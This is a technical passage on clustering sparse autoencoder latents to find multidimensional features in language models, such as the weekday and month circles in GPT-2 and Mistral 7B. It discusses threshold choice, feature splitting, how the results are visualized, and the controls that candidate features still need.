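At low thresholds, all latents ended up in one giant cluster. If ten of the 65,536 latents are weekday latents, the Jaccard similarity between that cluster and the set of weekday latents is only 0.00015. At high thresholds, each latent was in its own cluster. The weekday cluster appeared in between, over a range that Engels and colleagues describe as "reasonably stable", though they show it only as a plot.

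The number of neighbours mattered little, which makes sense if most latents have few close neighbours. If only two latents have a cosine similarity with a given latent above the threshold of 0.5, raising the limit from two neighbours to five adds three edges that the threshold then removes.

The giant cluster comes from chains of similar latents. In a random graph, one cluster contains a large share of the nodes once nodes average more than one edge each. Chains can merge clusters in a dictionary's graph in much the same way, although that graph isn't random. This may already have begun at a threshold of 0.5, where the Mistral graph had roughly 2,700 clusters with between 2 and 1,000 latents each. A cluster of 1,000 latents is unlikely to be one feature, so a threshold that works for weekdays is probably too low for another part of the same dictionary.

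The test needs a cluster that the researcher already knows, and it covers only one feature. It also favours the original settings, because the weekday cluster was found with a threshold of 0.5 and two neighbours, so it matches itself perfectly at those settings. For a ring of latents, the usable range of thresholds runs from the highest cosine with any outside latent that would link the ring to something else, up to the cosine between adjacent latents in the ring. This range varies by feature, and some features may have no usable threshold.

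A researcher could adapt the test to search for unknown features. For each cluster found at a threshold of 0.5, they would compute its best overlap with any cluster at 0.45 and at 0.55, then keep the clusters that hardly change. HDBSCAN selects clusters by a similar rule. But two nearly identical latents also stay together over a wide range of thresholds, so persistence alone doesn't make a cluster interesting.

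### Comparing the threshold with random directions

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.036 for GPT-2 Small ($d = 768$) and 0.016 for Mistral 7B ($d = 4{,}096$).

A dictionary has so many pairs that some are much further from zero. Among $m$ latents there are about $m^2/2$ pairs, and the share of random pairs with a cosine above $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$. The largest cosine is near the value of $t$ at which only about one pair remains:

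$$t_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{4\ln m}{d}}$$

The largest cosine similarity expected between random directions is about 0.23 for 25,000 latents in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 for 65,536 latents in Mistral 7B. Both figures are slight overestimates. A threshold below these values would link some latents by chance. The number of latents has little effect because it enters through a logarithm. With a million latents in Mistral 7B, the largest random cosine would be only about 0.12.

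A threshold of 0.5 is far above these values, but the decoder vectors in a trained dictionary aren't random. They concentrate in the directions where activations vary most. If 25,000 random vectors were spread evenly over only 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, their cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 15 pairs would have a cosine above 0.5. Latents with related meanings or effects also point in similar directions without forming a curve.

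Michaud and colleagues measured each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent in several SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Random vectors in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would have a highest similarity of around 0.1. The measured values were substantially higher, although few were close to 1.

Some of the highest cosine similarities involved dead latents, which never fire. In several SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined these in one SAE with about 262,000 latents, and in every case the neighbour hadn't fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had started to tile a manifold and then lost latents that came too close together,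 but they have no firm explanation. This is a reason to remove dead latents before clustering. They can't contribute to any reconstruction, but a method that uses only decoder vectors may still report them as part of a very tight cluster.

A shuffled dictionary is a better baseline than random directions. To make one, a researcher expresses the decoder vectors in terms of their principal components, shuffles each coordinate separately among the latents and rescales each resulting vector to length 1. This roughly preserves the spread in every direction but breaks up the groups. A threshold that produces large clusters in the shuffled dictionary is too low.

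There is no simple rule for converting a threshold from one model to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a cosine similarity threshold to decide whether latents from two SAEs of different sizes match. After some exploration, they chose 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Each threshold is about 19 times the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between random directions in its model, but for Mistral 7B, a threshold of 0.5 is 32 times the standard deviation.

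### Settings that control the size of clusters

In spectral clustering, the chosen number of clusters fixes their average size. For GPT-2, dividing 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters gives an average of 25 latents per cluster, whatever the SAE has learned. Individual clusters can be larger or smaller, but if the latents formed 5,000 groups of five, the clustering would have to merge most of those groups.

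Suppose ten weekday latents share a cluster of 25 with 15 others. If the other 15 fire on different tokens, they add stray points to the plot. If they fire on the weekday tokens, they also move the points that should form the circle. Using 2,500 clusters would reduce the average size to ten, but the algorithm might then split the latents for a larger circle across several clusters.

The number of clusters also has to change with the dictionary size. Splitting the Mistral SAE's 65,536 latents into 1,000 clusters would give an average of 66 latents per cluster, and keeping the average at 25 would take about 2,600 clusters. Engels and colleagues tested the settings of the Mistral graph but report no similar test for the number of clusters in GPT-2, so it is hard to know how much their GPT-2 results depend on that number.

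HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size also affects the result. If the minimum is ten, seven weekday latents can't form their own cluster, so HDBSCAN either labels them as noise or leaves them inside a larger cluster. If the minimum is two, any pair of near-copies can count as a cluster.

Some researchers remove small groups after clustering, which has a similar effect. For example, the study of preference data kept only groups of at least four latents, which would remove the circles that an SAE represents most compactly, with three latents.

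Many implementations of Louvain and Leiden have a resolution setting $r$, which multiplies the expected edge weight $k_i k_j/2W$ in the formula for modularity. With $r = 1$ this is ordinary modularity. Raising $r$ makes it harder for two groups to merge, because the edge weight between them must now exceed $r K_1 K_2/2W$, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are again their total edge weights and $W$ is that of the whole graph. This helps against accidental merging but can also cut up a ring. Take a ring of $n$ latents with no outside edges, in which every latent has an edge of weight $w$ to each of its two neighbours. Cutting the ring in half removes two edges, and this increases modularity if

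$$n > 2\sqrt{\frac{W}{r\,w}}$$

In a graph with a total weight of one million and ring edges of weight 1, ordinary modularity keeps rings of up to 2,000 latents together. With $r = 10{,}000$, the limit is 20. The limit is lower if the ring's latents have edges to the rest of the dictionary, since these raise $K_1$ and $K_2$. A resolution that isolates small features can therefore split larger ones, so it makes sense to run the algorithm at several resolutions.

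### Feature splitting

A broad latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE trained on the same activations, which is called feature splitting. For example, one base64 latent became three. One fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text.

Leask and colleagues studied how latents change with dictionary size, using eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent contributed information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicated it, so they called it a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used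 the cosine thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4 to separate the two groups.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest matches there have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.29 higher. So a small dictionary may lack the latents for a given feature, and clustering cannot find a feature that the SAE has missed.

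Larger SAEs can also combine features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE represents coloured shapes with six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours these combined latents, even though colour and shape are independent.

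These combined latents can make a larger dictionary produce a false candidate, even though the model has not changed. If the six original directions are perpendicular, a threshold graph connects none of the small SAE's latents. In the larger SAE, the decoder vector for "blue square" lies halfway between blue and square, so its cosine is 0.5 with "blue circle" and 0 with "red circle". At any threshold up to 0.5, all nine latents form a single cluster that spans five dimensions. This cluster is separable, and so not a true multidimensional feature, because the colour of an object gives no information about its shape.

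The same process can weaken co-activation. In the small SAE, the latents for blue and square fire together on every blue square. In the larger one, a single latent represents blue squares, and no two of the nine combined latents fire together when there is only one object. This may partly explain why, according to the project page *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, the latents of GPT-2 Small depart from independence most clearly in small SAEs. Firing patterns may therefore be more useful for clustering in small dictionaries and decoder vectors in large ones, although nobody seems to have compared the two systematically.

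Leask and colleagues looked for combined latents by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. The meta-SAE represented each of the original SAE's 49,152 decoder vectors as a sum of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, a latent for Albert Einstein was a combination of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

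Unlike the clustering algorithms described earlier, a meta-SAE can put a latent in more than one group, so the Einstein latent can belong with both scientists and Germany. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and each meta-latent is still a single direction. It could find the direction that all weekday latents share, but it would probably split the weekday circle over several meta-latents, as an ordinary SAE splits it over several latents.

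Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two models and none of the very large SAEs, but adding more latents seems unlikely to solve the problem of combined latents.

### Why a threshold does not carry over to a larger dictionary

Splitting a curved feature into more latents brings neighbouring latents closer together. In an evenly spaced ring, doubling the number of latents halves the angle between neighbours.

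| Latents in the ring | Angle between neighbours | Cosine | At a threshold of 0.5 | At a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60° | 0.50 | one cluster | isolated latents |
| 12 | 30° | 0.87 | one cluster | isolated latents |
| 24 | 15° | 0.97 | one cluster | one cluster |

A threshold of 0.9 might work well in a dictionary with 24 latents on the weekday circle but find nothing in one with 12. With a threshold of 0.5, the ring stays together when moving from the smaller dictionary to the larger one, but latents that combine features may link it to other features. A threshold of 0.8 would remove the links of a combined latent that lies halfway between two perpendicular directions. It would also keep a ring of 12 latents together, but it would break a ring of six.

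When the number of latents representing a feature doubles, the angle between neighbours halves if the feature is a circle, but shrinks only by a factor of about 1.4 if it is a sphere. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.5 would therefore have to rise to 0.87 for the circle and 0.74 for the sphere. Doubling the dictionary may not double the number of latents for each feature, because that depends on how training distributes them.

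### A model of how SAEs allocate their latents

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model by Ari Brill, originally for the scaling of neural networks, to ask how an SAE divides its latents among features. They assume that each latent serves one feature only, that its decoder vector lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. They acknowledge that real SAEs violate these assumptions. Under them, the SAE's average loss is a sum over features:

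$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = m$$

Here $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature, and $m$ is the dictionary size.

If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each feature. The best allocation of $m$ latents is then one for each of the $m$ most common features, so doubling the dictionary size doubles the number of features it contains.

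For a manifold, additional latents can keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, which leads to

$$n_i \propto p_i^{\,1/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features in the dictionary grows in proportion to $m$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because more and more latents go to common manifolds. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large contains only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a $\beta$ well below $\alpha$, and all others were single directions. An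 SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

A circle is unlikely to cause this problem. The formula for the average total strength of evenly spaced latents implies that more latents can remove about $\pi^2/3n^2$ of the sparsity penalty, which corresponds to $\beta = 2$. A circle that occurs ten times less often than another of the same size would then receive $10^{1/3}$, or about 2.2, times fewer latents. If weekdays have 12 latents, the rarer circle has five or six. At a threshold of 0.5, the weekday latents form a cluster, but the rarer circle's latents may be split up. Any search with a single threshold would therefore be biased towards common features.

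If all features were circles and $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the dictionary would give each feature already in it about 41% more latents, and the rest of the added latents would go to new features. A ring of 12 latents would grow to 17, and the cosine between neighbours would rise from 0.87 to 0.93.

SAEs could use many more latents to represent manifolds with more dimensions. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres. For spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of only about 0.05.

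The other exponent, $\alpha$, is harder to estimate. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, and found that the frequency falls off with an exponent of -0.74 in one and -0.57 in the other. They infer that $\alpha$ could be between 0.5 and 0.7. But by their definition the exponent should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ about -0.26 and -0.43. The paper's derivation assumes a positive $\alpha$, but with a negative $\alpha$ the same allocation formula puts these SAEs in the harmless regime, since $\beta$ cannot be smaller than $\alpha$. The firing rates of latents may also be a poor guide to the frequency of features, because tiling spreads one feature over many rarely active latents. A second estimate, which Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives values between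 0.07 and 0.34.

The best evidence against runaway tiling comes from toy data with a varying radius, where the loss levelled off when the number of latents reached about twice the number of dimensions. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The SAEs had probably learned separate latents for the positive and negative directions of each axis, which for a circle means four latents at right angles or opposite to one another.

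Representing a multidimensional feature with orthogonal latents would be efficient for an SAE but bad for clustering by direction. Neighbouring latents would have a cosine similarity of 0, so no useful threshold would link them. A larger dictionary wouldn't help, because training wouldn't favour adding more latents for that feature. At least one real feature behaves differently, since Engels and colleagues found weekday latents with similar decoder vectors.

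The cosine similarities between latents in real SAEs are also some evidence against heavy tiling. If hundreds of latents shared a circle, each would have a cosine of almost 1 with its nearest neighbour, but such values were rare in the Gemma Scope SAEs. They were more common in an SAE with 7,680 latents for the image model InceptionV1, though Michaud and colleagues note that these latents could just be duplicates. The evidence is weaker for manifolds with more dimensions, where latents can be farther apart. If 1,000 latents pointed in random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace, a typical latent would have a cosine of only 0.89 with its nearest neighbour.

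### Comparing clusters across SAEs

Since so much depends on the settings and on the SAE, a cluster is more convincing if it also turns up in another SAE. Its latents probably won't have close matches there. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their Llama SAEs, individual latents matched poorly, but the layout of the points on a given manifold matched well. (They measured this with optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of objects at the lowest total cost.)

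The agreement on layout is partly expected because, according to the same paper, an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry in some way. Two good SAEs will therefore agree on the shape of the weekday points when all their latents are compared, but a clustering method could still group the latents of one SAE badly. The comparison also used manifolds that the researchers had chosen beforehand.

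But it does suggest a way to check unknown clusters, which is to compare the points they reconstruct and not the latents they contain:

1. Take two SAEs for the same layer of the same model, ideally with different random starting points, and cluster the latents of each separately.
2. Run the same text through both SAEs and compute the restricted reconstruction for each cluster, meaning the part of the SAE's output that comes from that cluster's latents.
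3. For each cluster in the first SAE, find the cluster in the second that is active on the most similar set of tokens.
4. For each of the two clusters, find the plane in which its reconstructed points vary most, or a subspace with more dimensions if the feature seems to need one. Compute the angles between the two planes.
5. On tokens where both clusters are active, check whether the two reconstructions put the points in the same places.

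Both reconstructions lie in the model's own activation space, so their planes can be compared even if the latents of one SAE are rotated around the circle relative to those of the other. If the two planes coincide, the cosines of both principal angles between them are 1. For two random planes in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosines would be at most a few hundredths.

A cluster that passes is probably not an accident of one training run, but it may still not be an irreducible feature. Dates and names in email headers would occur together in both SAEs, and two large SAEs could both learn the nine latents for coloured shapes. A smaller second SAE would help with the coloured shapes, because its six perpendicular latents wouldn't form a cluster. But some real features would also fail, since a ring of ten latents in the large dictionary might have only five in the small one and no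 longer form a single cluster at the same threshold.

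## From a cluster to a candidate subspace

A cluster is only a list of latents. To see what the latents represent together, a researcher runs many activations through the SAE, computes the restricted reconstruction of each one (the part of the SAE's output that comes from the cluster alone) and looks at the shape that the points form. Engels and colleagues do this for every cluster in turn:

```
for each cluster C:
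    points = empty list
    for each activation x in a large sample:
        f = encoder(x)                    # strengths of all latents
        if f[i] > 0 for at least one i in C:
            add the sum of f[i] * d[i] over all i in C to points
    find the principal components of points
    plot or score the points on pairs of components
```

The condition in the middle drops every input on which no latent in the cluster fires. Without this condition, if a weekday cluster fired on one token in 500, 499 of every 500 points would be at the origin, and the first component would mostly show whether the cluster fires.

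### A worked example

Suppose a cluster has four latents, one for each season. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Their decoder vectors have one direction in common, which is the first coordinate below, and differ in a plane:

- spring: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- summer: (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- autumn: (0.8, -0.6, 0)
- winter: (0.8, 0, -0.6)

Latents for neighbouring seasons have a cosine similarity of 0.64 and those for opposite seasons 0.28, so a threshold graph at 0.5 puts all four in one cluster. Each latent fires alone on two of the sample's nine tokens, once weakly and once strongly.

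| Token | Latent that fires | Strength | Restricted reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | spring | 5 | (4, 3, 0) |
| B | spring | 25 | (20, 15, 0) |
| C | summer | 5 | (4, 0, 3) |
| D | summer | 25 | (20, 0, 15) |
| E | autumn | 5 | (4, -3, 0) |
| F | autumn | 25 | (20, -15, 0) |
| G | winter | 5 | (4, 0, -3) |
| H | winter | 25 | (20, 0, -15) |
| I | none | – | dropped |

The eight remaining points have mean (12, 0, 0). Their variance is 64 along the shared direction and 58.5 along each of the other two coordinates, so the shared direction is the first principal component. A plot of components 2 and 3 shows two squares, one inside the other, with the seasons in order around each. A plot of components 1 and 2 shows a wedge, so a researcher who looked only at that plot would miss the cycle.

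### The cone

With more latents and more values of the strength, the nested squares become nested rings, and the points form a cone with its tip at the origin. The distance along the axis is the overall strength, and the angle around it is the season. The "intensity" direction that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is the axis of such a cone. This direction is usually the first component, so the circles usually show best in the plane of components 2 and 3. The weekday circle in Mistral 7B is also in that plane.

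The intensity direction comes first only if the strength varies enough. Write the decoder vectors of an evenly spaced ring as $a\,u + b\,r_i$, as before, and let one latent at a time fire with a strength of mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance along the axis is then $a^2\sigma^2$, and along each direction in the plane it is

$$\frac{b^2(m^2+\sigma^2)}{2}$$

If the season latents fired with strengths of 10 and 20 instead of 5 and 25, the variances would be 16 along the axis and 45 in the plane, and the circle would move to components 1 and 2. This may be why Engels and colleagues see the circle in the top two components when they plot the model's activations on prompts of a fixed form, such as "Two days from Monday is". The weekday always appears in the same kind of sentence in these prompts, so its strength probably varies little.

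The cone shape comes partly from the SAE, because latent activations are never negative. The restricted reconstructions of any cluster therefore lie in a cone with its tip at the origin, whatever the model represents. The arrangement of the points around the cone's axis is the informative part.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, took the restricted reconstructions of the GPT-2 years and of the Mistral weekdays and months, scaled every point to length 1 to remove the strength, and plotted three principal components. In the season example, this scaling would turn tokens A and B into the same point, (0.8, 0.6, 0), and leave a flat ring. The loops for real weekdays and months instead weave up and down through the third component, which a plot of the first two hides.

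The paper suggests that such bending is useful to the model. Later layers read activations largely through linear projections, and a curve that bends through more dimensions lets a projection compute more functions of the position along it. If that is right, a researcher who keeps only the best-looking plane may throw away part of the feature.

Modell and colleagues also checked whether the points for years follow calendar order. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and ordered the points by their distance along these links from the average point for 1900. The rank correlation with the calendar was 0.97 by Kendall's measure and over 0.99 by Spearman's, where 1 means identical order. This is better evidence than a plot, but it requires knowing that the cluster is about years, and they had kept only the tokens for years of the twentieth century. Scaling to length 1 also gives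 a token on which the cluster barely fires as much weight as one on which it fires strongly, so noise near the tip of the cone can spread over the whole loop.

### Four views of the same group

The restricted reconstruction is one of several ways to visualize a group of latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared four of them on the weekday and colour manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B, using the same groups of three latents as in their comparison of similarity measures.

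| View | Plotted points |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | the activation $x$ itself |
| Projection onto the decoder subspace | the part of $x$ that lies in the span of the group's decoder vectors |
| Restricted reconstruction | the sum of $f_i(x)\,d_i$ over the group |
| Latent strengths | the numbers $f_i(x)$, used directly as coordinates |

They drew the first three views with principal component analysis and treated the raw activations as the ground truth. The projection onto the decoder subspace reproduced the continuous shape most faithfully.

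In the season example, the projection and the restricted reconstruction can disagree. Suppose the activation for a token about late spring has the component (16, 9, 6) in the cluster's subspace, between spring and summer. The spring latent fires with strength 20, but the summer latent stays below its firing threshold. The projection keeps the point at (16, 9, 6), while the restricted reconstruction moves it to (16, 12, 0), along the spring direction. This happens because the encoder rounds the position to the nearest latent. The projection avoids the rounding because it uses only the decoder vectors. It also keeps anything in the subspace that the SAE represents with latents outside the cluster, which matters when the cluster has three latents but the SAE has spread the manifold over many more.

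Plotting the strengths as coordinates loses more information, because it treats the decoder vectors as perpendicular. Tokens A and C, for spring and summer, are 4.2 apart in the restricted reconstruction, and tokens A and E, for spring and autumn, are 6 apart. In the strength coordinates, both distances are 7.1. All the seasons are then equally far apart, and only tokens where two latents fire together still show the order of the seasons.

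The projection keeps everything the model represents in that subspace, including parts of unrelated features that are not perpendicular to it. This comparison could hardly reveal that weakness, because Bhalla and colleagues used sentences that vary mainly in one respect, which left little to interfere. Ordinary text contains many unrelated features, and the projection keeps more of them as the cluster grows. On average, a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space keeps a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of a random vector. That is 0.07% for three latents in Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 3% for 25 latents in GPT-2 Small, but 24% for a cluster of 1,000 latents in Mistral 7B, if their decoder vectors are linearly independent.

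The choice of latents may also have favoured the projection. If Bhalla and colleagues chose these groups as they did in their test of capture, the span of each group fitted the manifold well by construction, whereas the span of a cluster from an unsupervised search may not.

The two views work well together, with the latents' firing used to select the relevant tokens and the projection used to place them. The projection can't select the tokens itself because it gives a nonzero point for nearly every input. Engels and colleagues made a similar check in Mistral by projecting the activations from their weekday prompts onto the plane they had found by clustering. The points formed a clear circle, so the circle in that cluster isn't just a product of the encoder.

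### Scoring the clusters automatically

Looking at plots of a thousand clusters is slow, so Engels and colleagues also computed two scores for each cloud of points in a plane, which measure how close the cloud is to being separable and how close it is to being a mixture.

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the axes:

$$S = \min_{\theta}\ I(a_\theta;\, b_\theta)$$

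Here $a_\theta$ and $b_\theta$ are the coordinates after a rotation by $\theta$. To estimate $S$, Engels and colleagues centre the points, rescale them to a standard size, clip them to a square with sides of 6 and divide the square into 40 by 40 cells. They compute the mutual information from the share of points in each cell, repeat this for 1,000 angles and keep the minimum. $S$ is close to zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent, so a high value suggests that the feature is multidimensional.

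The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow straight band:

$$M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

Here $f$ is a point in the plane, and $v$ and $c$ set the direction and position of the band. The band's half-width is $\epsilon = 0.1$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line. A gradient-based search runs for 10,000 steps to find the band containing the most points. If that band contains many points, part of the feature is probably absent on many inputs, so a low value is a good sign.

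A perfect circle scores above zero because a band along its edge holds about 22% of the points. Seven equally common points on a circle score 2/7, or 0.29, and four score 0.5, because a band can cover two of them in either case. The index therefore puts features with few values at a disadvantage. For example, the seasons would look more like a mixture than the weekdays even if the model arranged both in perfect circles.

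For each of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, Engels and colleagues computed both scores in the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, using fewer planes for clusters with few latents. They averaged each score over the planes and ranked the clusters by $S(1 - M_\epsilon)$. Of the clusters they had already picked out by eye, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

They also tried sorting the clusters by each score separately and giving each cluster the better of its two positions. The three clusters then ranked 8, 105 and 12. Someone who inspected only the top 100 would have found all three circles with the earlier ranking but missed one with this ranking, although both use the same two scores.

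The ranks show that the scores are informative, since three clusters chosen at random would all rank in the top 28 only about once in 50,000 tries. But the scores can't replace inspection, because at least seven clusters ranked above every known circle under either formula.

Averaging causes some of the imprecision. A circle in components 2 and 3 lies fully in only one of the four planes, and the other three can lower its average score. The screen also omits planes such as that of components 2 and 4 and never scores three components together, so it could rank a sphere or a strongly bent loop poorly.

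The mutual information estimate is biased upward because, with 1,600 cells and a limited number of points, two independent coordinates look dependent by chance. The standard approximation puts this bias at up to about 0.1 bits for 10,000 points and 0.5 bits for 2,000, and the published procedure does not correct for it. For comparison, Engels and colleagues describe 0.37 bits as a medium value in one of their synthetic tests. Clusters that fire rarely could therefore rank too high unless every cluster contributes the same number of points.

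### How the picture can mislead

When only one latent in a cluster fires, the restricted reconstruction is a positive multiple of that latent's decoder vector, so the point lies on a ray from the origin. If this happens on every input, as in the season example, the plot consists of spokes, and the decoder vectors alone determine their arrangement. Scaling every point to length 1 reduces each spoke to a single dot. The encoder may have rounded off intermediate values, so gaps between the dots don't show that the model lacks them.

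Spokes can also look like a circle. Suppose four latents for dog breeds share a "dog" direction and are otherwise equally far from one another, like the corners of a tetrahedron. A tetrahedron looks like a square from the right angle. If the shared strength takes up component 1, a plot of components 2 and 3 can show the breeds evenly spaced around a ring, even though every pair is equally far apart. Component 4 distinguishes the breeds from the seasons, because it has as much variance as component 2 or 3 for the breeds but none for the seasons. Any plot of a supposed circle should therefore include the variances of the components.

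If a cluster is missing a latent, the shape it recovers is incomplete. Without the autumn latent, tokens E and F would have activated nothing in the cluster, and the procedure would have dropped them. A token between summer and autumn would have kept only its summer part and moved onto the summer ray. The ring would have become an arc from winter through spring to summer, which looks like a line instead of a cycle. Bhalla and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama when they rebuilt manifolds from a growing number of latents. Each latent added a roughly straight local piece, and the pieces covered the whole shape only gradually.

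An unrelated latent has the opposite effect and adds a dimension. Suppose the season cluster also contained a latent for words in capitals that fires with strength 30 on half of the tokens for each season, and whose decoder vector is perpendicular to the others. Its variance would be 225, so it would become component 1, and the overall strength would move to component 2 and the circle to components 3 and 4. A second latent of this kind would push the circle to components 4 and 5. Engels and colleagues inspected components 1 to 4 of the GPT-2 clusters by eye, so they would then have missed the circle. With a third such latent, the automatic screen would not have detected it either.

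Some latents belong only partly to a cluster. If a latent fires on both seasons and hotel prices, the plot contains both. Partly because of such latents, Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents after training "a workaround, not a solution".

### What a candidate still needs

A clear shape in the restricted reconstruction is a hypothesis about the model, and two checks can test it using only data that the search has already produced. First, the raw activations should show the same shape when projected onto the candidate subspace. Second, the variances of the components should drop after the number of dimensions needed to represent the shape. It also helps if the order of the points makes sense, although this is much easier to judge for weekdays than for a cluster that nobody can name.

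A candidate should also do better than random groups of latents. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) made this comparison when searching an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Levinson computed restricted reconstructions in the same way but looked for simplexes (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents), which a model could use to represent probabilities for a few hidden possibilities. The search selected 13 clusters. As a control, Levinson randomly divided the latents into groups of the same sizes as the real clusters. Three of these groups passed the same geometric screen, which suggests that about three of the 13 selected clusters could be accidents.

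Random groups are also a weak control, because their latents are unrelated. A harder test would use groups, such as the dog breeds, whose latents have similar decoder vectors but don't form a curve.

Levinson then tested whether the shape contains information that a single latent lacks. If the latents only cover different regions of a subspace, which Levinson calls a tiling artifact, the best latent may predict the model's next token as well as the full position in the simplex. For each cluster, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose predicted probabilities varied most and fitted linear models to those probabilities, using either the position or a single latent. The position did significantly better for five of the 13 clusters, either near the corners of the simplex or in its interior. None of the three random groups passed according to the text and the reported values, but one did according to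 a table caption.

A reducible feature can also pass this test. A position has at least two free coordinates, and two unrelated features will usually predict more together than either does alone. For example, a cluster that combined weekdays with capital letters could pass. Levinson raises the same possibility for the cluster with the most consistent advantage, whose 26 latents may mix several overlapping distinctions. A stricter test would compare the position with the best pair of latents.

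The most direct evidence comes from a causal test, in which one moves the activation to another place in the candidate subspace and checks whether the model's output changes accordingly. This test also needs controls. Levinson pushed activations towards a corner of a simplex and had another language model judge whether the generated text matched that corner's label. Eight real clusters scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the three random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one real cluster scored higher than the best random group. Labels such as "formal" and "conversational" are vague enough for a judge to find them in many texts, so an intervention is more convincing on a task with a right answer, such as naming the day two days after Monday.

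## What the searches have found

Researchers have so far used clustering to find only a few multidimensional features that they could name. The evidence is strongest for the weekday circle, because Engels and colleagues also used the plane they found by clustering to change a model's answers.

### Calendar circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

In layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, Engels and colleagues inspected about 500 of their 1,000 clusters and found three circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters. They found the days of the week and the months again, but no "other obviously interesting and clearly irreducible features".

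Circles made up 0.6% of the inspected clusters in GPT-2 and 0.1% in Mistral. At the same rates, the uninspected clusters would contain about three more circles in GPT-2 and one more in Mistral.

The two percentages are hard to compare because they depend on how many clusters the algorithm divides the dictionary into. Dividing GPT-2's latents into 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000 would halve the percentage even if the same three circles turned up. The number of circles per dictionary is more informative, and it is three for GPT-2 and two for Mistral. Engels and colleagues had SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 and three layers of Mistral, but report clusters for only one layer of each model.

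The order of the points is some evidence that the circles aren't accidents. Ignoring rotation and reflection, seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders and twelve months in about 20 million. Even if someone looks at six planes for a cluster, the chance of seeing the weekdays in calendar order by luck is at most one in 60, and for the months it is negligible. However, the model might only treat neighbouring days as similar, without using the circle.

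In GPT-2, the points for days sit at the corners of a seven-sided figure and the points for months at the corners of a twelve-sided one, with nothing in between. Mistral's circles also have points between the corners. The word "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons lie among the months, with "winter" between December and January. This suggests that the positions between days and between months also have meaning, but it isn't conclusive. A model with a separate direction for each day could represent "weekend" by adding some of the Saturday direction to some of the Sunday direction, and the sum would also lie between the two.

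Engels and colleagues also looked for intermediate positions without using an SAE. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane in which the plain weekdays vary most. The early version of each day moved towards the day before, and the late version towards the day after.

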